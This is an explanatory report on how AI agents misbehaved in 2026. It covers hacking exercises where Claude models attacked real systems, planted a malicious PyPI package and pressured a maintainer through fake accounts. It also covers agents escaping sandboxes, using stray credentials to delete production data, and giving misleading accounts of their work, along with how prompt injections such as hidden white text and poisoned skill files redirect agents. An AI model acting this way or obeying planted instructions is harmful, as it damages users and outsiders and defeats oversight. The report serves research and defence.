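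Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise's files that a user at the fictional company regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had yet registered. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number to register one and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. After the model published the package, 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new uploads. One machine leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company that owned the machine. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

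In the other three incidents, the intended method had failed. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and reached the internet. After long testing, it concluded that this internet was a sealed replica, and it broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target, a fictional company, without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. The same thing happened in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one the model downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

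An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It then broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, or that their targets belonged to the exercise, and the company believed them. In September it withdrew that interpretation and instead diagnosed biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

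### Why the models carried on

Some of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from comparing Mythos 5 with fresh copies of itself. Anthropic showed the copies the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. The internal research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, during the period when it was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

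Anthropic then used resampling, which meant returning the model to a chosen point in the transcript, editing what it saw there and letting it continue many times. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, evidence against the simulation should have reduced the attacks. When Anthropic added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model gave up the original upload only when a line of text stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

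Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made no difference, and the model still engaged the target in about two-thirds of runs. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, where nearly all the engagement was just reading, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. A clear statement of what is off limits might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident. The evidence for Mythos 5 is less reassuring, because the warning had to be both unambiguous and recent to work.

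Anthropic tested how recent a reminder had to be to stop Mythos 5. Near the points where the model did harm, the company reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. The company calls this a momentum effect and saw it in all three incidents it studied closely. The effect resembles the goal drift in the simulated investment fund, where agents appeared to copy their own past behaviour.

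Letting the model end the task worked better. Anthropic told the internal research model that it could stop without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In runs resampled from the moment it discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. In runs resampled from a later point, after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option to stop therefore has to be available early, and the Opus 4.6 incident shows that it also has to work.

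The research model had no such exit, so its decision to stop when it recognised a real company may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, letting it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs.

These experiments are limited because other AI models classified most of the outputs, and because the resampled runs began with a history that already contained harmful actions, which may have encouraged more. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs of more doubt about the simulation in Mythos 5 than appeared in its written output, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

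### Newer models and the role of training

To gather more evidence than a handful of transcripts, Anthropic built simulated versions of the broken exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as fake an identity, plant a malicious package, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

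The improvement is probably real, but the rates mean little outside the test because the AI system that ran it was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated at least part of the situation as fake. It was right to, since the test was a simulation, but the results therefore don't show how it would have behaved in a real system.

A second set of tests gave agents ordinary software engineering, data and operations tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst performer, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 is higher in its own chart, at 70%. The behaviour therefore occurs outside hacking exercises and in more than one model.

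Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. Mild biased reasoning, most often an argument that the tests would not check a broken rule, fell from 3.4% of attempts to 2.0% as Mythos 5's training went on. OpenAI saw cheating rise with training, but the two companies measured different behaviours in different models, which may explain some of the difference.

The evidence that training can reduce the problem is stronger. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on a few tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other skipped those tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now believes removing the tasks was a mistake. When it later gave a half-trained copy of the model more training of this kind, the copy averaged about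 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

Nearly all of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Anthropic announced plans for an independent review by METR in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August), and has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. METR's October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the company's wider claims about risk, but it was based solely on Anthropic's own report.

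### Cases found by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5 between 25 and 28 July. AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, so this time there was no misconfiguration. It reviewed 122 runs of two hacking exercises and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions occurred in a single run out of 35.

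The count of 19 actions overstates how widespread the behaviour was, since most of them belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer of a real software project, and disputed that person's warning. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, states that the attempts failed and that no real-world harm is known. Even so, someone with no connection to the test had to deal with an agent trying to deceive them.

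METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the broadest collection of cases. It lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR began it for a report on risks in February and March 2026 and has added to it since. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of models' abilities, 24 from an AI agent's search of public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

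METR rates each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and on deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest is resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involve both overreach and deception. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

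The catalogue cannot show how common overreach is. METR picked the most interesting of its own cases from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and it does not know what companies failed to notice or chose not to report. Twenty-one of the 24 public incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. That probably has more to do with how much Anthropic discloses than with how its models compare with others. The catalogue is useful mainly because METR believes most of the public incidents happened during real use, whereas the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases did not.

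### The containment objection

The summer's incidents can be seen as failures of containment, because the developers had switched off safeguards, asked the models to attack something and then let them reach the internet. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating the cases as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents found a way out to the internet, while Anthropic's had been connected by accident and AISI's on purpose. Martin argues that what the cases had in common was that "they weren't being monitored".

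OpenAI's own measurements are the best evidence for this view. After the incident, the company tested how often a model attacked infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym. Using the scaffold and standing instructions of its Codex product, instead of the brief, generic instructions used in research tests, could cut the rate by more than 99%. Anthropic found that its action classifiers, which check each step before it happens, would have stopped two of its three main incidents, and it agrees that properly isolating the environments would have prevented all of its incidents.

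Poor containment explains how the agents were able to do harm, but not why they tried. Anthropic initially accepted containment as the explanation but dropped it after resampling, because Mythos 5 went ahead just as often when it had good reason to think its target was real. Escape attempts in ordinary coding tasks and METR's cases from real use are also hard to blame on a badly configured hacking exercise. Better containment would have prevented these particular incidents, but it does not protect against an agent that has legitimate access to a user's files, accounts and payment cards.

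There are also reasons to be cautious about the hundredfold reduction. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and reports what the settings *can* achieve, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. Much of the effect may come from telling the model to stay within bounds. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of this kind lost more than half its effect within three turns. However, that reminder was a single message to an agent already set on an attack, whereas Codex has its instructions from the start. Prompts helped far less in the study by Shayegani and colleagues, perhaps because it is easier for an agent to respect a stated boundary than to notice a danger nobody has mentioned.

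The cases give little evidence that the agents had plans of their own. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Two of the models stopped or tried to stop. The Hugging Face agents fit this description less well. METR found that some of them ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help other agents cheat.

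## How text an agent reads can redirect it

In a prompt injection, an outsider deliberately misleads an agent by planting instructions in something it will read, such as a web page, an email, a scientific paper or a post on a network for agents. The incidents of July 2026 were different because nobody had set out to mislead the agents.

### One stream of text

The model receives the developer's and user's instructions in the same prompt as everything the tools have returned. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than those of a web page. But the labels are also text, and the weighting is learned in training, so it sometimes fails. Nothing in the basic agent loop stops a sentence in an email from influencing the next tool call.

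The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the website's database. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces both problems to mixing trusted and untrusted content. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model receives both in a single input, and users often want it to follow instructions in the content it reads. For example, a model that ignored every instruction in an email couldn't "do what Maria asks in her email."

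Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the morning's email by importance. The agent requests the inbox, and the scaffold adds forty messages to the prompt. One is a newsletter from a shoe shop, which has used the small print to ask any AI assistant to put the newsletter at the top of the list. The prompt now contains two requests about the order of the messages, one from the user and one from the shop. If the model acts on the shop's request, it writes a tool call that marks the newsletter as urgent. The scaffold carries out the call because the user allowed the agent to apply labels, and the newsletter appears above more important messages, such as one from the bank.

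The harm is small only because the shop asked for something trivial. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes an email whose hidden text asks the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The sender doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to thousands of inboxes. If such an attack reached 100,000 agents and worked on one in a thousand, it would still compromise about 100 of them.

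An injection can also outlast the task if the agent copies it into its notes. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested instructions planted in agents' memory, with ten trials per case, and found that success depended on the action requested. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus ever gave away login credentials, but GPT-5.5 favoured the attacker's chosen brand in all ten trials, while Opus never did. GPT-5.5 may have followed the brand instruction because a stored note about a brand looks much like a real user's preference.

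### The three dangerous conditions

According to Willison, an injection can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent that handles email usually has all three. Removing any one of them blocks the theft but also makes the agent less useful.

| Condition removed | Effect on the attack | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
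| Access to private data | The agent has nothing worth stealing | Help with the user's own email, files and accounts |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Outsiders cannot plant instructions | Web browsing and email from strangers |
| A way to send data out | The agent may gather data but cannot deliver it | Automatic replies, since the user has to send every draft |

Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, met all three. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, hid instructions in web pages, for example as white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarize such a page, it could fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. A list on Willison's blog, *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, includes a similar demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Instructions in tiny type on a web page led the agent to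 collect credentials and code, then send them out by having a browser subagent visit a malicious site.

Willison reports that companies promptly fixed almost all the cases in their own products, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could be sent out. The model remained as easy to mislead as before. Blocking every route is difficult because any web request can carry data, even one that only loads an image. Users can also recreate the problem by connecting an email tool from one company to a web tool from another, since the combination may meet all three conditions even though neither tool does alone.

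Data theft requires all three conditions, but other harms require fewer. An agent that can't send data out can still delete files if a stranger emails it instructions to do so. Reading a malicious page can also be enough to make it give its user a false summary.

### Success rates on fixed attacks

Early measurements were alarming. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) connected copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site to a virtual desktop. Each agent had an ordinary job, such as installing software with the help of a forum thread, and the attacker could write only where any user could, for instance in a comment. The researchers combined nine jobs with 24 attack goals in four variants each, making 864 tests. The main tests began on the page containing the malicious text, so that an agent would not count as safe merely because it never found the text. An agent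 based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved the attacker's goal in 42.9% of tests, and OpenAI's Operator did so in 7.6%. Agents attempted the goal more often, in up to 92.5% of tests, but often lacked the skill to finish.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reexamined six earlier studies whose headline attack success rates mostly fell between 42% and 98%. The high figures came largely from models that had been retired by June 2026, or from the weakest model in each study. Four of the six studies used both a retired model and unreleased attack texts, so nobody could repeat those studies.

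Saban then rewrote the published techniques by hand and tried them on newer models in a simulated browser. Of the 793 episodes, 564 were single-step tests on two older models, where attacks succeeded about 6.5% of the time. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded, which puts the true rate below 2.6% with 95% confidence. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its standing instructions told it to follow any notices on the page, so the resistance seems to come from training.

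That resistance did not carry over to programming. Coding agents can load skill files, documents that explain how to do a particular kind of job. When Saban hid a harmful step in such a file, the best attack succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. Saban attributes this to developers training their models mainly against browser attacks, which researchers test most. Another likely reason is that skill files are meant to give instructions, so an agent can't dismiss them as data.

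The same distinction may explain a conflict between the two studies. A later version of *RedTeamCUA* reports that attacks succeeded in 50% of complete runs with Claude Opus 4.6, which is from the same generation as the model that resisted all of Saban's browser attacks. Liao and colleagues placed their attacks among installation steps that the user wanted the agent to find and follow. Saban's agents had tasks such as requesting leave or checking a bank balance. These tasks require no advice from strangers, so a planted instruction is easier to recognise as foreign.

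System cards from the second half of 2026 report low success rates for prompt injection on most fixed tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's August figures for three versions of GPT-5.6, instructions hidden in material the agents read succeeded in 2.9% to 3.8% of attempts. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.8%, compared with about 0.05% when the attacker wrote to the model directly as its user.

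Anthropic's September card reports results on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public hacking competitions. The chance of an attacker succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. It was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The comparison between companies is inexact because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the public versions of the other models may have included some.

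The Decoder had earlier reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. The later figure was 4.8%, but the model had not necessarily become easier to attack. The test had gained 670 attacks, and the later figure also counts replies from older models, which take over when a filter blocks Opus 5.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test shows whether known attacks still work, but a real attacker can revise an attack that fails. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and it also reports tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios.

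In September, Gray Swan provided a stronger version of this attacker for coding tasks, trained longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts on each of the same 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before answering. The filters in the last column check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

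| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 looked like one of the safer models on the older test but was the most vulnerable of the four on the newer one. Even with filters, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

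The figures for Fable 5.1 include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a filter flags a request as involving hacking. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, although the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. The combined figure matters more to users, because the filter can pass their task to a model that resists these attacks less well.

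An independent test of attacks that adapt gave similar results. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Perplexity and two American universities, collected more than 32,000 injections from real web pages and tried 1,024 cases on seven agents. If an attack failed, other AI models studied what the agent had done and rewrote the planted text, for up to 64 attempts in all. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After revision, the rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five agents. The researchers did not run this attack on Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

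Many of these successful attacks only changed what the agent told its user. Attacks that aimed to change the agent's answer succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 41% of tasks, while those that had to change something else, such as a file or a message, succeeded on 8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually do not know the exact task and repeated attempts raise their chance of being caught. The risk of being caught is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because most of these agents are on public sale and an attacker can practise on a private account, then send the victim only the version that works. Attacks also carry over between models. Chen and colleagues found that 28% of their tasks were open to attack on all seven agents, and Anthropic's browser test uses attacks developed against Opus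 4.7 that still sometimes work on newer models.

Not knowing the agent's task is a more serious handicap for an attacker. It probably explains part of why real injections rarely work as written but work more often after researchers revise them to fit a known task and agent. The low attack success rates on fixed tests are therefore good evidence that the strongest browser agents resist most of the injections they now meet on ordinary web pages, but not that they would resist an attacker who can guess the task and rehearse the attack, as someone targeting a particular company often can.

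Some results also suggest that agents are becoming harder to redirect. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, attackers facing a model without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The September card's test of agents that work through a graphical screen also allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The tests may differ in difficulty, and the coding results above show that a better attacker can quickly change such a figure.

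### Filters and false alarms

The simplest defence is a filter that scans incoming text for planted instructions. It can help even when it uses the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and found that, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised it as an attack when asked separately. While working on another task, a model apparently overlooks attacks that it can detect when asked to look for them.

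Screening web pages for attacks produces false alarms, because ordinary pages are full of instructions such as "click here to continue". GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model in the study, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. A small model that the researchers trained for the purpose raised false alarms on 1.35% of pages in HTML, the code behind a web page, and caught about 98% of attacks in that format.

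Even that false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages, ten of which contain an injection. The small model would catch nearly all ten and raise about 135 false alarms. If each alarm interrupts the user, people will learn to dismiss them, as Claude Code users did with permission requests. The study's clean pages are copies of suspicious pages with the injection removed, so everyday pages may cause fewer alarms.

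Willison also argues that a filter that stops 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security, because an attacker can keep looking for the 5% it misses. Liao and colleagues tested four added defences, some of them designed for prompt injection, and found none adequate.

### Separating instructions from data

Developers can also try to restore the separation between instructions and data that databases have. One way is to train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything a tool returns. This leaves the agent as flexible as before, but the ranking is learned behavior that an attack can still defeat. Saban cites an attack in which a second model, trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, succeeded 72% of the time against a version of GPT-5 with this kind of training.

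A stricter approach builds the separation into the scaffold, so it does not depend on the model's judgment. For the email task, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the messages, gets an importance score from 1 to 5 for each, and sorts them. A separate model reads the messages but has no tools, and the scaffold accepts only a number from it. At worst, the shoe shop's newsletter can get a score of 5. It cannot make the agent forward anything, because the program has no forwarding step and is fixed before the messages are fetched.

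CaMeL, a 2025 design, extends this idea to tasks that do send data out. It records where each piece of data came from, and ordinary software checks that record before every tool call. A rule might allow the agent to send a file to an address the user typed, but not to one that appeared in a stranger's email. If the rules are right, the protection holds no matter how persuasive the stranger's text is.

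The main drawback is that the planner must settle the steps before anything reads the data, so it struggles with tasks whose steps depend on that data. If the user says "Do what Maria asks in her email", the agent must either refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or let the email shape the plan, which again allows the email to redirect the agent. Someone also has to write rules for every tool that are strict enough to keep data from escaping but don't block legitimate work. Willison adds that such designs help only the developers who build them in, not people who connect tools from different sources themselves.

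Even a perfect separation of this kind protects an agent's actions more than its answers. If the user asks which of two hotels is better, the reading model has to judge the hotels' own pages, and a sentence planted there can still sway its answer. Attacks on an agent's answer also succeeded most often in Chen and colleagues' test.

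## Agents that operate a computer

A computer-use agent can do serious damage even when there is no attacker, hacking exercise or harmful request. In 2026, users reported that agents had deleted a company's live database, tens of thousands of a programmer's files and a law professor's teaching notes, each time during a routine task.

### A clean-up task from start to finish

Suppose the owner of an online shop is short of disk space and asks an agent to "clean up the old test copies of the website". The agent has to find the copies, decide which to delete, delete them and check the result.

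An agent that works through the screen may misjudge where to click and press Delete instead of Save. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class this as a general mistake that more capable models should make less often. A model can also read the screen correctly but misunderstand what it shows. In tests described in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet mistook fake pop-up windows for real system messages, while the more capable Claude 4.5 Opus often recognized that they did not come from the browser.

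An agent that works with files and commands relies heavily on names to tell what files and folders contain. A folder called "shop_old" may hold a test copy of a website, or it may hold the live site under a name someone chose years ago.

The agent then has to turn the request into a plan. The owner did not say which copies count as old, or that the live shop must be kept. Many businesses keep a test system, called staging, alongside the live one, called production. Developers make the two as alike as they can so that tests are realistic. As a result, the only visible difference may be an address or one word in a settings file. An agent that overlooks this difference can carry out a sensible plan on the wrong system.

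An agent usually acts with its user's permissions, so if a shop owner can delete the shop's live website, the agent can too. It may also be able to do things the owner never intended, because computers often hold credentials left over from earlier projects. A common example is an access token, a string of characters that gives any program holding it control over an account. An agent that gets an access error may find a token elsewhere and use it to get around the error.

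Small slips can also make a command far more destructive than the agent intended. In December 2025, Willison posted Claude's diagnosis of a command that Claude Code had run on a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The first three folders were ordinary, but `~/` is shorthand for the user's entire home directory. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series by Docker, whose software isolates programs from one another, describes another way this can happen. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When it later tried to remove the folder, the computer read the name as the shorthand and deleted the home directory.

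Finally, the agent checks its work and writes a closing message. A deletion command normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent needs another test, and the obvious one is to check whether the disk has more free space. But free space increases whether the agent deleted the test copies or the live shop. The agent can then truthfully report that it has freed 40 gigabytes and wrongly conclude that the task is done. Other false reports involve deception, as in some of the METR incidents.

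### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. According to Botcrawl, which summarises Crane's account, the agent searched through unrelated files and found a token for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It used the token to delete a volume (a virtual disk), but this was the wrong one and held the production database. The same request deleted the volume-level backups. Crane wrote that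 the deletion took nine seconds.

The PocketOS agent's search for other credentials resembles the case in Anthropic's incident log. The token it found worked on production as well as staging. One mistaken assumption about which volume it was deleting was enough for the agent to delete both the original and the backups that should have limited the damage.

Reports disagree about how much PocketOS was to blame. Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors and described the job as staging work. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company used the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. Both descriptions can be true. The job belonged to staging, but a token that also gave access to production meant the two environments were never properly separated.

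When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This "confession" made the story famous, but it is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a model produces such an explanation by reading the record of the run and writing a plausible account. If the list is accurate, it is more useful as evidence that written rules were in place and did not stop the deletion.

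6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the incident disrupted the business for 30 hours and that Crane and Railway have both since said the data is back. Railway's statement makes this the best-supported of the year's well-known deletion cases, but Crane is still the only source for how the credential problem led to the deletion.

### The 48,000 files

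In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, and nobody has independently verified the claim.

The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent's tasks included rebuilding a test environment, and that it completed most of them. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, quotes the developer's instruction: "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original."

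The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written. The test copy contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. A safe clean-up removes the link and leaves the other folder alone. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them out of the test copy and deleted the live files there.

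If this account is right, the agent was trying to follow a clear instruction but was wrong about where the copy ended. Wording the same rule more firmly would probably have changed nothing, because the agent already thought it was deleting only the copy. At PocketOS, by contrast, a rule against using credentials from outside the task would have covered what the agent did.

The developer also lost the project's history. Programmers usually record every version of their files with a program called Git, which stores the record in a hidden folder inside the project. This record lets programmers undo a bad edit, but a deletion across the whole project can erase the record too. SC Media UK reports that the history was unrecoverable and other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

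Watching the agent would not have helped much, because the script deleted about 470 files a second. A person who needed ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost nearly 4,700 files.

### The law professor's notes

William Baude, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in early November to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. He wrote on X that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lectures and his current syllabus while he was at lunch. Карпенко (2026) quotes the post in Russian translation in *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*.

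Cross notes that neither the model nor the interface is public, so it is unclear whether the agent misread the request, a tool malfunctioned or the agent had more access than the job required. Its access was certainly too broad, since renumbering one old document does not require the ability to delete a current syllabus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent blamed its "own carelessness". Like the PocketOS confession, that statement does little to explain what went wrong.

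Baude recovered everything because Dropbox, which stored the files, keeps earlier versions on its servers. Claude did nothing to make this possible. A professor who kept the same folder only on a laptop could have lost a year of work by making the same request.

### Other reports of lost files

Docker describes how Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. In *CRITICAL BUG*, an unverified post on Google's developer forum, a user of the company's Antigravity agent claims to have lost decades of personal files that had no copy in the cloud.

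Newer models can still delete users' files by mistake. A Tom's Hardware report, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and erased it while trying to undo an error. Another report, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, describes a deletion that happened after a safety system had switched the user to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The switch may have contributed.

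These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents delete things they shouldn't, because people post about disasters and not about clean-ups that went well. Many who lose files presumably never post about it. Users can also blame the wrong program. One programmer who had accused Claude Code of repeatedly erasing unsaved work later traced the loss to their own tool, which was running on the same machine.

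### Testing agents with harmless requests

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving many agents the same tasks on a simulated computer. OS-Harm, a benchmark of 150 tasks that Kuntz and colleagues published in 2025, divides the risks of computer use into three categories: misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour. Misbehaviour is when the agent does something unsafe even though the user's request is harmless and nobody is attacking the agent. This category includes both honest mistakes and overeagerness, and all the cases above belong to it.

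Models have become fairly good at avoiding harm on OS-Harm. When Ding and colleagues ran it, Claude 4.5 Sonnet behaved unsafely in 9.0% of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 9.3%. They suspected that such tests make agents look safer than they are, because a model can recognise and refuse an openly malicious request. They therefore built OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in which every request looks innocent. Sonnet behaved unsafely in 73.0% of these tasks and Opus in 48.0%.

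Two experts wrote the OS-BLIND tasks by hand, in 12 categories. In 159 tasks, the danger, such as a fake login page, is already on the computer. In the other 141, the setting looks normal and the agent causes the harm by doing what the user asked, for example by sending someone outside the company a document that contains passwords. Visiting a fake login page counts as safe unless the agent enters personal details there.

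The table shows the share of tasks in six categories that ended in harm.

| Category (number of tasks) | Example of harm | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential phishing (64) | Entering personal details on a fake site | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Pop-up attacks (50) | Clicking to trust a fake message | 94.0% | 44.0% |
| Malware (32) | Running a malicious script from an email | 50.0% | 28.1% |
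| Data leaks (25) | Sending a file of credentials to an outsider | 92.0% | 44.0% |
| Code injection (13) | Running a project's setup script without reading it | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Harassment (12) | Forwarding an abusive message | 75.0% | 66.7% |

The Claude models were the safest that Ding and colleagues tested. Of 15 agents and combinations of agents, 11 caused harm in more than 90% of tasks. The six open-source agents that worked alone never explicitly refused anything.

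The runs failed for different reasons. In the code injection tasks, both Claude models followed the instructions in the project's professional-looking introductory file and never opened the setup script. In the harassment tasks, Opus read the abuse and sent it on word for word, apparently treating delivery as different from writing. Better reasoning helped against disguised threats. Opus opened a suspicious email attachment and spotted code for stealing a key, whereas Sonnet checked such files too little or too late.

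Another weakness was that the Claude models rarely reconsidered a task once they had started it. When they refused, they almost always did so at the first step, before most of the harm in these tasks was visible.

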